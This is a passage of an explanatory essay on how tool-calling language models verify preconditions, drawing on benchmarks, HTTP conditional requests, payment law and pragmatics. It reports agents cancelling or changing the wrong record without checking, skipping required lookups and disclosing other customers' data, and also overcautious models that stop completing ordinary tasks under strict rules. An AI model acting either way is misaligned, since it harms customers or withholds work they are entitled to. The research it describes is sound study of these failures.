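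| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail, self-enforcing tools | 64 | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use | 200 | 52.5% | 51.0% |

Most of the gain came from the 26 airline tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The model also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks with gates, compared with only 8% without them.

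The small decline in the retail tasks could also be chance. Much of it came from a bug that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley tasks, the gate never rejected a call. These results support the explanation that gates help by adding checks that the tools lack.

The result for GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence, because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. But this newer model still attempted disallowed changes, and the gates rejected its calls in 43 of the 250 trials.

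The gates differed widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution didn't include the rejected call. By this measure, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. It was the only gate whose removal from a larger set of five lowered the success rate, but the drop was just 2 points, so the removal test doesn't by itself account for the 12-point gain.

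The gate that required the model to read a record before changing it is the most relevant to verification. It rejected 90 calls in which the model had skipped this step, but 20 of them proposed a correct change, the same one the reference solution made. Removing this gate from the set of five raised the success rate by 3 points. τ²-bench scores only the final state of the database, so a correct change counts as a success whether or not the model checked anything first.

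Gates of this kind work only for rules that code can decide from the database and the call. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, the GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 agents succeeded in all 16 trials of this task, compared with at most 1 of 16 without gates, because the gate checked the booking record instead of the customer's story. A bank could use a gate to check that account 4471 is open, but not to find out which of two Maras the customer means.

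The airline result also may not generalise far, because it comes from a single domain and Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on the same tasks. They didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the model's instructions would have worked as well. Part of the improvement may come from the explanations that accompany rejections, which tell the model what to fix. Blocking a bad call doesn't always lead the model to complete the task correctly. In one case, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

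### The right transfer without the check

τ²-bench would accept a lucky guess. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SOPBench*, make the check part of what the model has to do. SOPBench tests whether models follow standard operating procedures, the step-by-step rules that a business sets for its staff. Its first version, *AgentOrca*, explains the method in detail.

The model receives each rule in prose, for example "the transfer amount must not exceed the available balance", and has to follow it using tools that don't enforce it. A second system applies the same rule in code and serves as the standard of comparison. Both systems use the same tools and database, so any difference in results comes from how the model handled the rules.

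Every main action, such as a transfer, has one or more constraints, and each constraint has tools that can check it. If *rᵢ* is 1 when constraint *i* holds and 0 when it doesn't, the code decides whether the action may go ahead by computing

`r = φ(r1, r2, ..., rM)`

The function φ expresses how the constraints combine. A transfer might require an open account *and* a sufficient balance, whereas a login might accept a password *or* a social security number. Some procedures also require the checks to happen in a particular order.

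To pass a test case in AgentOrca, the model must meet three requirements:

1. It never takes an action whose constraints don't hold.
2. It leaves the database in the same state as the coded version does.
3. It makes the required checks before each action.

Suppose account 4471 is open, the customer has enough money, and the model sends the transfer straight away. The model meets the first two requirements but fails the third. Li and colleagues added the third because a model might otherwise bypass the procedure by guessing. They also generate versions of each task in which different constraints hold, so a model that always sends the money would be right when the account is open but wrong on the same request when it is closed.

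Whether this strictness is fair depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants one payment to arrive has no reason to object to a lucky guess, but a bank deciding whether to let a model make the next thousand payments has good reason to care how the model arrived at this one. The third requirement also fits normal usage, since people who call an account "verified" mean that a check took place, not only that the account would have passed one.

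The latest version of SOPBench, from June 2025, has 167 tools in seven areas of customer service and more than 900 test cases. Li and colleagues tested 18 models. Reasoning models such as o4-mini, released in April 2025, did best, while other strong models passed between 30% and 50% of the cases. The task was still hard for top-tier models, including GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Li and colleagues also found it easy to talk models into ignoring the rules.

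These pass rates don't show how often a model skipped a check, since a case can fail for other reasons. Newer models may also do considerably better. But for most of the models in that test, anyone who inferred from the policy that the model had done the required lookup would have been relying on rules that the model often failed to follow in some respect.

### Putting the check into the argument

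A developer can make the inference safer by changing what `transfer` accepts. In *Parse, don’t validate* (2019), the programmer Alexis King compares two ways of checking data. A validator checks a value and then discards what it has learned. A parser (here in King's sense, not the program that receives a call) returns a new value whose type records the result of the check. King's main example is a list that mustn't be empty, but the same idea works for accounts:

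```python
def validate_account(account: str) -> None:
    if not is_open(account):
        raise NoSuchAccount(account)

def parse_account(account: str) -> OpenAccount:
    if not is_open(account):
        raise NoSuchAccount(account)
    return OpenAccount(account)
```

Both functions make the same check, but after `validate_account("4471")`, the program still has only the string "4471", which is no different from an unchecked string. A programmer could delete the validation line and the rest of the code would look just as correct. After `parse_account("4471")`, the program has an `OpenAccount`. If `transfer` requires an `OpenAccount`, then before the code runs, a type checker will reject any call that passes a plain string.

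This protection works only if `parse_account` is the sole way to make an `OpenAccount`. King, who writes in Haskell, recommends hiding the ordinary constructor and offering one function that checks the input first, known as a smart constructor. Python restricts access less strictly, so a careless programmer could write `OpenAccount("banana")` and skip the check.

A language model's call is a piece of text, so it can't contain a value with a protected type. It can contain a token that only the checking function issues:

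```text
verify_payee(name="Mara Vogel", account="4471")
result: "pt_9c27e1"

transfer(amount=200, payee="pt_9c27e1")
```

When `verify_payee` succeeds, the bank's server stores a record of the account, the customer and the time under `pt_9c27e1`. `transfer` looks up this record and rejects any token that has none. A real token would need to be much longer, so that a model couldn't produce a valid one by chance, and the server would have to check that the token belongs to this customer. The token is evidence of verification because the server keeps its own record, whereas any sender can write `account_verified=true`, whether or not a check took place.

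In English, the new call would be something like "Send 200 euros to the account you checked". This presupposes a check, and so does "Don't send 200 euros to the account you checked". For the program, the check is still a precondition, for the same reasons as the account's existence. But the precondition is now about the past, and a reader who knows how the tool works and sees that the transfer succeeded can conclude that `verify_payee` ran.

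What else the reader can conclude depends on what `verify_payee` checks. If it issues a token for any open account, the token provides no evidence about Mara. If it also compares the name with the account holder's, the token is good evidence that a Mara Vogel owns the account, though perhaps not the Mara Vogel the customer knows. Neither check shows that the customer has agreed to the payment. To cover authorisation as well, the developer could include the amount in the check and have the customer approve the payment in the bank's app before the server issues a token.

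### When the check is out of date

A token can go out of date, just as the guard `if exists("4471")` can. If Mara closes her account after the assistant has verified it, the token still correctly records that the account was open at the time of verification. This will happen less often if tokens expire after a minute. To rule it out, the server has to make sure at the moment of the transfer that nothing relevant has changed.

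HTTP, the protocol that browsers and many other programs use to communicate with servers, has a method for this. A server can label each version of a record with an entity tag, or ETag. A program that wants to change the record sends the tag back in a header called `If-Match`, and the server makes the change only if the record still has that tag. Suppose the customer has a standing order for the rent and asks the assistant to raise it from 200 to 220 euros:

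```http
GET /standing-orders/rent

200 OK
ETag: "v7"
{"amount": 200, "account": "4471"}

PUT /standing-orders/rent
If-Match: "v7"
{"amount": 220, "account": "4471"}

412 Precondition Failed
```

Between the two requests, the customer used her phone to change the landlord's account number to 4502. The record's tag is now "v8", so the server rejects the assistant's request with error 412. Without `If-Match`, the server would have accepted the request and put the old account number back. Fielding and Reschke (2014) call this the "lost update" problem in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, an earlier version of the standard.

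In both cases the assistant relies on the record being as it was when the assistant read it. With `If-Match`, the request includes this assumption and the server tests it. A person could do the same by saying "If the order is still as I last saw it, raise it to 220 euros."

The header can also express the weaker condition that the record exists. http.dev's *If-Match*, a reference page for developers, explains that `If-Match: *` accepts any existing version. A sender can use the asterisk without having read the record, but would normally have to read it to obtain "v7". So the specific tag also provides some evidence that the sender, or whoever supplied the tag, has read that version, though it doesn't show that anyone checked the contents.

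The sender has to know that the server supports `If-Match`. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Thomson (2025) confirmed that the standard's requirement to evaluate `If-Match` applies only to servers that choose to handle it. In the same discussion, Reschke (2025) quotes the explanation that any "must" about a header carries an implicit "if you support and implement this field". A server that ignores `If-Match` therefore doesn't test the assumption, even though the sender has stated it.

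*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, proposes stricter rules for records that both people and automated programs change. A server would have to reject any change that lacks a specific tag, using error 428, "Precondition Required". An asterisk in place of the tag would not be enough. The server would also have to compare the tag and make the change in a single step, because otherwise two requests could both pass the comparison before either had changed the record.

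Under the draft, a program only needs the tag of the version on which it based its change, so it doesn't have to read the record again just before every change. The tag must cover everything that could make the change unsafe, including relevant permissions. For a bank, the tag should therefore change if the customer loses the right to use the account, even if the account number stays the same.

`If-Match` doesn't fit our `transfer` function as neatly. Jurkovikj points out that an ordinary tag applies only to the resource it came from, but a transfer typically reads the payee's record and changes others. The draft therefore includes a second kind of tag that several resources can share. A developer could get a similar effect by adding a parameter, as in `transfer(amount=200, account="4471", payee_version="v7")`, and having the function compare versions before it moves money.

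After error 412, http.dev advises fetching the record again, applying the intended change to the current version and submitting it with the new tag. For the rent, that means changing the amount to 220 and leaving the account number as 4502. A model might instead replace "v7" with "v8" and resend the rest of its old request. The server would accept the request because its tag was current, and the outdated contents would restore the wrong account number.

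### Who pays when nobody checked

Banks were executing payment orders automatically long before language models sent any, so lawmakers have had to decide who bears the loss when an account number is wrong. The main US rule on this question for wire transfers is section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt. New York's version, *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (New York State Senate, 2025), treats the first two of the four conditions very differently.

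If the account doesn't exist, nobody acquires rights as the beneficiary, and the beneficiary's bank cannot accept the order. This is close to the existence condition in the code of `transfer`, since the order doesn't take effect.

If the account exists but isn't the intended one, the order may well take effect. Suppose the order names Mara Vogel but gives the number 4471, which belongs to a garage. Unless the bank that holds the account actually knows about the mismatch, it may rely on the number and pay the garage, and it has no duty to compare the name with the number. LexisNexis (2019) explains that the rule is meant to promote automation, and that a bank's negligence in missing the mismatch is irrelevant.

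If the customer can prove that the garage wasn't entitled to the money, she doesn't have to pay for the transfer unless her own bank proves she had notice that the payment might be made using the number alone. A signed record saying so is enough proof. If she had notice, she has to pay and can try to recover the money from the garage. Otherwise, her bank bears the loss and can try to recover the money itself.

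Under the statute, a customer who has had notice bears the loss if the number is wrong, whether or not she checked it, so she has a reason to check. These provisions apply only when the order contains both a name and a number and the two identify different people. The call `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` contains no name that the number could conflict with.

The law requires even less checking of bank numbers than of account numbers. Under the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Intermediary Bank or Beneficiary's Bank* (2014), a bank that receives an order identifying another bank only by number need not find out whether the number belongs to a bank.

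The corresponding rule in the European Union is Article 88 of PSD2, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015). It concerns the "unique identifier", which for most transfers is the account number. According to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 88 Incorrect unique identifiers*, a payment made according to the identifier counts as correctly executed with regard to the payee the identifier specifies. If the customer supplied the wrong number, her bank isn't liable for the misdirected payment, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. A 2023 proposal for a new payment services directive would repeal PSD2.

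Article 88 therefore measures correctness by the number, much as a parser does, and not by whom the payer meant to pay. Another version of the rule, also published by Better Regulation, makes this more explicit by describing a wrong identifier as one that doesn't belong to "the person to whom payment was intended to be made". The bank is still not liable when the identifier is wrong in this way.

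Since 9 October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 has separately required banks in the euro area to offer verification of the payee. Before a customer authorises a credit transfer, her bank arranges a free comparison of the name she entered with the account holder's name and warns her if they don't match. She can still go ahead. If the bank fails to provide the check and a payment goes to the wrong person as a result, it may have to refund her, so it can no longer rely on Article 88 in every case.

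This check needs a name as well as an account number. An assistant whose only payment tool is `transfer(amount, account)` cannot pass on the name "Mara Vogel", so the developer would have to add a parameter or collect the name separately. The customer also has to see the result, because she decides whether to continue after a warning. If the bank returns the warning to the model and the model sends the transfer anyway, the call will look the same as one made after a perfect match.

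## What happens to a user's false assumption when a model turns it into a call?

The request "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the description. Suppose two passengers have that name, one with reservation FR-5113 and the other with FR-5832. The model searches, finds FR-5113 and sends `cancel_reservation(id="FR-5113")`. That reservation exists, so the call's precondition holds, and the airline's program cancels it even though it may belong to the other passenger.

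The assumption disappears in two steps. First, the model replaces the user's description with an identifier. A user who refers to "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes there is only one, but "FR-5113" belongs to a single record however many passengers have that name. The parser then checks the identifier and finds nothing wrong, because the call is valid even when the user's assumption is false.

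A user's explicit statements can disappear in the same way. "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" becomes something like `delete_folder(id="FD-2210")`, because the schema has no place for the second sentence. If the folder contains a file, the program deletes the file too.

The model is usually the last reader that could detect the false assumption. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often miss it, and that whether they catch it depends largely on what their lookup tools return.

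### Kaplan's loaded questions

Designers of database systems faced a simpler form of this problem in the 1970s. Suppose an employee asks a database "Which of Anna's orders arrived late?" when Anna has never ordered anything. A search for late orders finds nothing, so a program that reports only the search result answers "none", and the employee may conclude that all of Anna's orders arrived on time. Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), which Zhao and colleagues cite among work on detecting false presuppositions, handled such cases by correcting the presupposition. Here, the reply could be "Anna hasn't placed any orders."

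The false assumption about Sophia Silva is harder to catch. The search for Anna's orders returns nothing, which is itself a warning, but the search for Sophia Silva returns a valid reservation. The employee can also question a strange answer before she acts on it, whereas a user whose request leads straight to a cancellation may learn about the second reservation only afterwards, if at all.

### When the model may act

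David Lewis held that listeners accommodate a missing presupposition "provided that nobody objects". Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a model, a tool result can serve as the objection. If the search for Sophia Silva returns one reservation and `total_matches: 2`, the result contradicts the assumption that there is only one reservation.

Zhao and colleagues turn this idea into a standard for when a model may act. Let *σ* be the model's evidence, meaning the set of situations that could have produced what its tools returned. Let *φ* be a claim behind the request, understood as the set of situations in which it is true. Then:

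```text
The model may carry out an action if, for every claim φ behind it,
    σ ⊆ φ            (the claim is settled), or
    φ ∈ Q ∩ V        (the claim is resolved), or
    φ ∈ D            (the claim is disclosed)
```

A claim is settled when it is true in every situation consistent with the evidence. For example, a search that lists all matches and returns one reservation settles the claim that only one fits. A claim is resolved when the model has asked the user about it (*Q*) and the user has either given an answer that supports the action or authorised the action anyway (*V*). A claim is disclosed (*D*) when the model tells the user that the claim is in doubt while the action can still be undone.

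The evidence can also refute a claim or leave it open. A count of two refutes the claim that there is only one reservation. A search that returns only the first match leaves that claim open even if it is true, because the result would be the same if there were two reservations. When the claim is left open, the standard requires the model to ask every time, or to act reversibly and tell the user.

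### Two situations that look the same

Zhao and colleagues prove that if a model's lookups return the same results in two situations, the model will act without asking equally often in both, however capable it is.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations for Sophia Silva | FR-5113 | FR-5113 and FR-5832 |
| What the search returns | FR-5113 | FR-5113 |
| Chance that the model cancels without asking | 80% | must also be 80% |

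The model chooses each move from the request and the results so far. At the start these are identical in both situations, so its first move has the same probabilities in both. If that move is a search, it returns the same result in both, so the probabilities of the next move are also the same. The same holds for each later move until the model either acts or asks the user a question. The user's answer can distinguish the two situations, because the user may know something that the lookups don't reveal.

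In practice, two situations may differ slightly, for instance in identifiers and flight details. The model's probability of acting can then differ between them by at most their *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability of any set of possible transcripts. If that distance is 0.05 and the model acts 80% of the time with one reservation, it acts between 75% and 85% of the time with two.

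The proof implies that stricter instructions that make the model less likely to act on a false assumption also make it less likely to act on a true one. If a new line in the prompt lowers the chance of acting from 80% to 30% when there are two reservations, it must also lower it to 30% when there is only one. The model cannot distinguish the customers this protects from those it questions needlessly unless a lookup returns new information.

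### One match shown, two matches counted

To find out what models do with different lookups, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva. Each model had a search tool, a tool for reading one record, and a tool for an irreversible action. Its instructions described only its role, such as travel assistant. Each request stayed the same while the search tool and the number of matching records changed. Each model attempted every request five times per condition, for a total of 80 runs per model in each condition.

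The table gives the share of runs in which the model took the action. The first column of figures pools 36 earlier models from many developers, though one has no result for the condition marked with a note. The other columns cover the newest models Zhao and colleagues could get.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
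| The first of two matches, with no warning | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result in the second row reflects the tool more than the models. The tool's description was like that of the tool that lists everything, so a model that trusted the description had good reason to think there was only one reservation.

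The count refutes the assumption just as a full list does, yet 23 of the 36 earlier models acted in more than half of their runs when they received the count, compared with 6 when they received both records. Most could state the number of matches correctly when asked separately, so the earlier models often acted despite having the information.

Whether the models acted depended on whether the second record had appeared in the results. Given the count, a model could fetch that record with one more search. The earlier models did so in 855 runs and then acted in 8% of them, but they acted in 74% of the 2,025 runs where they didn't fetch it. Since the models chose whether to look, some of this gap may only show that cautious models tend both to look and to hold back. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, changed in the same direction when Zhao and colleagues raised its reasoning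 effort from low to high. It went from fetching the second record in 8% of runs to 95%, and from acting in 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time there was only one match.

The newest models fetched the counted record in every run and never acted on either match. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, listed both of Sophia Silva's reservations with their routes, dates and fares, and asked which one to cancel. Without a count or note, the same models acted about as often as they did with a single match. The proof requires roughly this result, because their lookups gave them almost no way to tell the two cases apart.

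The earlier models rarely told the user about the other match. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of these models an action that could be undone. Of the 12 that acted after receiving a count of two, 11 mentioned the other match to the user in at most half of those runs. Telling the user afterwards in a single sentence would have met the standard in these cases.

### Assumptions that the user states

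The request about the folder tests an assumption that the user states ("It is empty") instead of taking for granted. In conversation, people can object to statements more easily than to presuppositions. "No, it isn't" is a natural reply to "It is empty", but an odd one to "Delete the empty folder." One might therefore expect models to check what users state more carefully than what they presuppose.

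Zhao and colleagues compared deletion requests with and without the claim that the folder was empty, using 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the claim was true. When the search result showed that the folder contained one item, these models deleted the folder in 67% of runs if the user had said nothing about its contents, but in only 28% if the user had said it was empty. When the folder was empty, the claim raised the deletion rate from 83% to 95%. A count of the contents now worked as well as a list.

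Deleting a full folder isn't a mistake in itself, so the 67% is not an error rate. The claim gave the models something to compare with the record.

Adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" had the opposite effect, raising the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among the 18 earlier models that acted reliably on a single match. The sentence states what the original request presupposed, and the count of two shows that it is false. So stating an assumption outright doesn't always lead a model to check it. Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the earlier models tested claims about the record they were going to act on, but accepted claims about other records unless those records were in view. The two sets of requests also differed in wording and subject, which may explain the result instead. The newest models read both reservations despite the user's assurance and never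 cancelled one.

A workshop paper by Sahoo (2026), *Evaluating request assumptions in tool-using language models*, compared stated and presupposed assumptions in what it calls additive requests. Linguists call words such as "too" and "also" additive. For example, "Send Mara 200 euros too" presupposes that someone else is getting money, which the user could instead state in a separate sentence. According to Zhao and colleagues, models made fewer unsupported calls when the user stated the assumption, but two of the three models also made fewer supported ones. Those two may have become more hesitant without getting better at telling true assumptions from false ones.

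Users can also be wrong about which function the model should call. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and added one sentence recommending the wrong function. They tested 11 models, most of them open-weight models trained for tool use, on 197 cases. On average, the models called the recommended function in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded confident, and still did so in 27.7% when the user hedged.

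Some of these calls didn't affect the result because the benchmark, like τ²-bench, scores only the final state of the data. In a related test, Waqas and colleagues put the false advice in a tool's output instead of the user's message. Among tasks that succeeded both with and without the advice, the models followed it in 14.5% of cases. An extra call could still be harmful when the final state is correct, for example if it looks up someone's medical record.

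### The right tool and the wrong customer

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, give a name to what happened to Sophia Silva. An *entity binding failure* occurs when a model chooses the right tool and applies it to the wrong thing. If *t* is the tool and *e* the entity that the model chose, and *t\** and *e\** are the correct ones, then the condition is:

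`t = t*  and  e ≠ e*`

One study tested five models on 60 short office tasks, such as emailing the right Alex or rescheduling the right meeting. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs.

These percentages come from a small set of tasks designed to cause trouble, so they don't indicate how often the failure happens in offices. Most of the failures also came from two kinds of task. Models that acted directly on the request were wrong every time the correct meeting depended on dates and context, and every time the request fitted several things equally well. In the second kind, any action counted as wrong, and these models weren't allowed to ask. They made no mistakes with document versions or customer accounts.

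Zhao and colleagues studied the same failure in longer conversations, using tau-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its retail tasks include a function that finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. In the original data, no two customers share both, so the function never returns the wrong customer. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and tested 13 earlier models on those tasks, with another language model playing the customer.

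When the lookup returned the other customer first, the models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of the conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. In over 90% they also revealed something from the other customer's profile or orders. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, which never acted on a counted second record, changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations where nothing in the lookup's result indicated a second customer.

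Zhao and colleagues then compared this lookup with three others. One returned every match, and another returned every match with part of the street address hidden. The third was the *street check*, which returns no identifier until the street matches one of the customers:

```text
find_customer(name="Chen Johnson", zip="78701")
error: 2 users match; street_address is required

find_customer(name="Chen Johnson", zip="78701", street_address="503 Elm Avenue")
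result: chen_johnson_4204
```

The table shows results for the 13 earlier models when the simulated customer knew the street, averaged over runs where the other customer came first in the database and runs where she came second.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
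| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| No second customer in the data | – | – | 66.0% |

Listing every match helped, but the models often opened both profiles to find the right one and then repeated details from the wrong one. Hiding part of the address made this less common, but in nearly two thirds of conversations the model still named the other customer's street when it asked which address was right. The third column doesn't count a street name alone as revealed data.

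The zeros for the street check follow from its design, since a truthful customer can never cause it to return someone else's account. The 66.5% is more informative because it shows that the extra question didn't stop the models from finishing their tasks.

The street check also restores a presupposition the call had lost, that only one customer fits the user's description, by making it a precondition of the lookup. If the assumption is false, the result is an error instead of a valid identifier. A self-enforcing `transfer` function can't do this for account 4471, because it receives the account number and not the description.

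Zhao and colleagues list several limits. The main experiment used 16 requests per kind of assumption and one sentence of instructions, so the percentages could change with the wording. It covered only two kinds of assumption, that one record fits and that a record is empty. The three newest models ran only some of the conditions. The retail study covered one type of business, ran one conversation per model and task, and used a second customer whom Zhao and colleagues had invented. They didn't test the street check with customers who lie about their street or don't know it. A real shop would also need to authenticate people, because the check gives an account identifier to anyone who knows the address.

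### Does asking help?

In the experiments with Sophia Silva, asking the user would have prevented the mistake. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle faulty requests in general and whether letting them ask questions helps. They took 350 tasks that at least two of three reference models could solve and had language models rewrite them with four kinds of fault. These were a *flaw of premise* (a false background assumption or a condition that can't be met), an unclear goal, missing or distracting details, and ambiguous wording.

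When the seven models couldn't ask questions, false premises reduced their success rate on database and operating-system tasks by an average of 41% relative to the original requests. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 91% to 58%. On web-service tasks, false premises reduced the average success rate by 34%, the largest reduction from any of the four faults on those tasks.

Bao and colleagues also measured how often models used a high-risk tool before clarifying anything with the user. In the database and operating-system tasks with a false premise, the models did so in over 70% of cases. This figure may overstate the danger, because only messages to the user count as clarification. A model that looked up the facts first and then acted on what it found would still count as reckless.

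Permission to ask improved every model's results on false premises in the database and operating-system tasks. Qwen3, for instance, rose from 51% to 69%. With web services, Bao and colleagues report that asking made things worse, but three models account for nearly all of the decline on false premises:

| Model | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 54% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 2% |
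| Qwen3 | 46% | 18% |
| GLM-4.7 | 57% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | 34% |

Bao and colleagues found that the option to ask questions sometimes led models to write malformed calls, or to give up when a web service returned a confusing message. These are faults in how models handle an extra option, and they give little reason to think that the questions themselves did harm.

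### The cost of checking too much

Asking questions can leave more tasks unfinished, even when models handle the questions well. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested two methods that let the model act only if the evidence for one target was strong enough. In the simpler one, the best candidate had to score above a threshold and beat the second-best by a set margin. The scores were notional, because the model judged the evidence itself by following a structured prompt. Both methods eliminated wrong targets, but the models completed only 32% of tasks with the simpler method and 26% with the other, down from about 74%.

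Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that neither method asked needless questions, but they count a question as needless only if the task had a single plausible target. Their figures imply that only 5 of the 60 tasks had no determinable answer, yet the simpler method did not act in 68% of runs. Compared with acting directly, it prevented wrong actions in 26% of runs and correct ones in about 42%. That might be worthwhile for deleting documents, but probably not for opening them.

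Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found a similar problem in question answering, where no tools change any data. Many systems extract a question's presuppositions, check each one and correct those that seem false. The methods best at catching false presuppositions were generally the worst at answering ordinary questions, because their fact-checking step also rejected true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without reference texts rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions, but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones.

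The balance matters because most questions have no false presupposition. Wang and colleagues judged that about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations had one. Suppose each of 100 questions has one presupposition, 13 of them are false, and a system checks them as accurately as Gemini did with the cancer questions. It would rightly object to about 12 questions and wrongly object to about 58. Gemini did better with web search on another set of questions, built from facts in a public database, where the same calculation gives about 12 right objections and 21 wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13% rate, simply answering the question was the best method overall.

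That weighting treats an uncorrected mistake and a needless correction as equally bad, which is hard to defend for actions that can't be undone. A needless question about Sophia Silva takes her a few seconds to answer, while a wrong cancellation may cost someone a holiday. If *p* is the chance that a second reservation matches, *L* the loss from a wrong cancellation and *c* the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

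`p × L > c`

If one request in 500 has a second match, with a loss of 300 euros each time, the expected loss is 60 cents per request. Some customers would rather take that risk than answer the question every time. The standard of Zhao and colleagues doesn't allow for this, since it requires looking or asking however unlikely a second match is. In its defence, a model behind a first-match lookup can't estimate how likely a second match is, and the person who loses the flight may not be the one who saved a few seconds by skipping the question.

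Strict instructions can stop models from acting when they should. Zhao and colleagues told the 36 earlier models to ask whenever a description fitted more than one record or a record contradicted the user. This cut how often they acted when the search counted a second match from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the models then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match, and just 7 became cautious only in the right cases. In the retail tasks, a note that other customers might match, together with a rule that such a lookup didn't identify anyone, did even more harm. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol went from completing 67 of 80 tasks to 2, although there was no second customer in the data. The rule left an email address as the main way to identify a customer, and the simulated customers didn't have one.

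A lookup that reports the number of matches avoids most of this problem. If there is a single match, the claim is settled and the model can act at once, as the newest models nearly always did. Many tools already have access to this information. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found 85, outside the benchmarks, that limited their results without indicating that more might exist. In 73 of these, the underlying service supplied such a sign but the tool dropped it. The survey wasn't a random sample. Nearly all of these tools also return at least ten records, so a model would normally see both Sophia Silvas. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first match when several records could fit the description.

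## Can a call implicate anything to a program that draws no inferences?

A clerk who has Mara's invoice for 400 euros may take `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` as a hint that the customer is withholding half the payment, while a parser only transfers the 200 euros.

The call implicates nothing to the parser under Paul Grice's definition. A sender who mistakes the parser for a person may still be trying to implicate something, and some philosophers would count the attempt as an implicature. Some other programs do infer what a sender implies, so this answer applies to parsers, not to all software.

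### Grice's three conditions

In one of the examples in Grice (1975), *Logic and Conversation*, a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." She hasn't said that the garage is open, but her remark would be irrelevant if she thought it was closed. For Grice, a speaker who says *p* and thereby implicates *q* does so conversationally if three conditions hold:

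1. The speaker is to be presumed to be following the maxims, or at least to be cooperating.
2. What she said fits that presumption only if one supposes that she thinks *q*.
3. She thinks the hearer can work out, or grasp intuitively, that this supposition is needed, and she would expect the hearer to think that she thinks so.

Grice adds that a conversational implicature must be calculable. A hearer may grasp it intuitively, but there must be an argument that could replace the intuition. The clerk might argue: "The customer wants me to pay 200 euros. She owes 400, and she knows I have the invoice. I have no reason to think she's being careless. Paying half makes sense if she wants to hold back the rest, and she knows I can see that. So she means that she wants to hold back the rest."

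The clerk can't be sure, since the customer may be short of money or paying in instalments. According to Grice, when several explanations are possible, the implicature is that one of them is true, and the list of explanations may be open-ended.

It doesn't matter much that the call is a request and not a statement, because requests carry implicatures too. In an example from Marcu, "Give me that book, please" normally implicates that the speaker wants the book now. Grice admits that he wrote his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that the maxims need widening to cover directing what others do.

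### The case against implicature

The argument that a call to a parser implicates nothing has four premises:

1. The parser is the call's only reader.
2. The parser doesn't presume that the sender is cooperating.
3. The call makes sense to the parser without any supposition about what the sender thinks.
4. The parser can't work out what the sender thinks, and the sender has no reason to believe that it can.

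The second premise is true but may not settle much. Grice's phrase "is to be presumed" could mean that people do presume the speaker is cooperating, or that they should. Saul (2002) takes it the first way in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*. In one of her examples, a referee writes that Cedric, who wants a job in philosophy, is punctual and types well. She expects the committee to realise he is a poor philosopher. But the committee has heard a false rumour that she always writes uncooperative letters, so it doesn't presume she is cooperating, and Saul concludes that the implicature fails. If Grice's phrase instead means that people should presume cooperation, the first condition holds, because the referee deserved that presumption. The careful sender of a function call might deserve it too, even if the parser presumes nothing.

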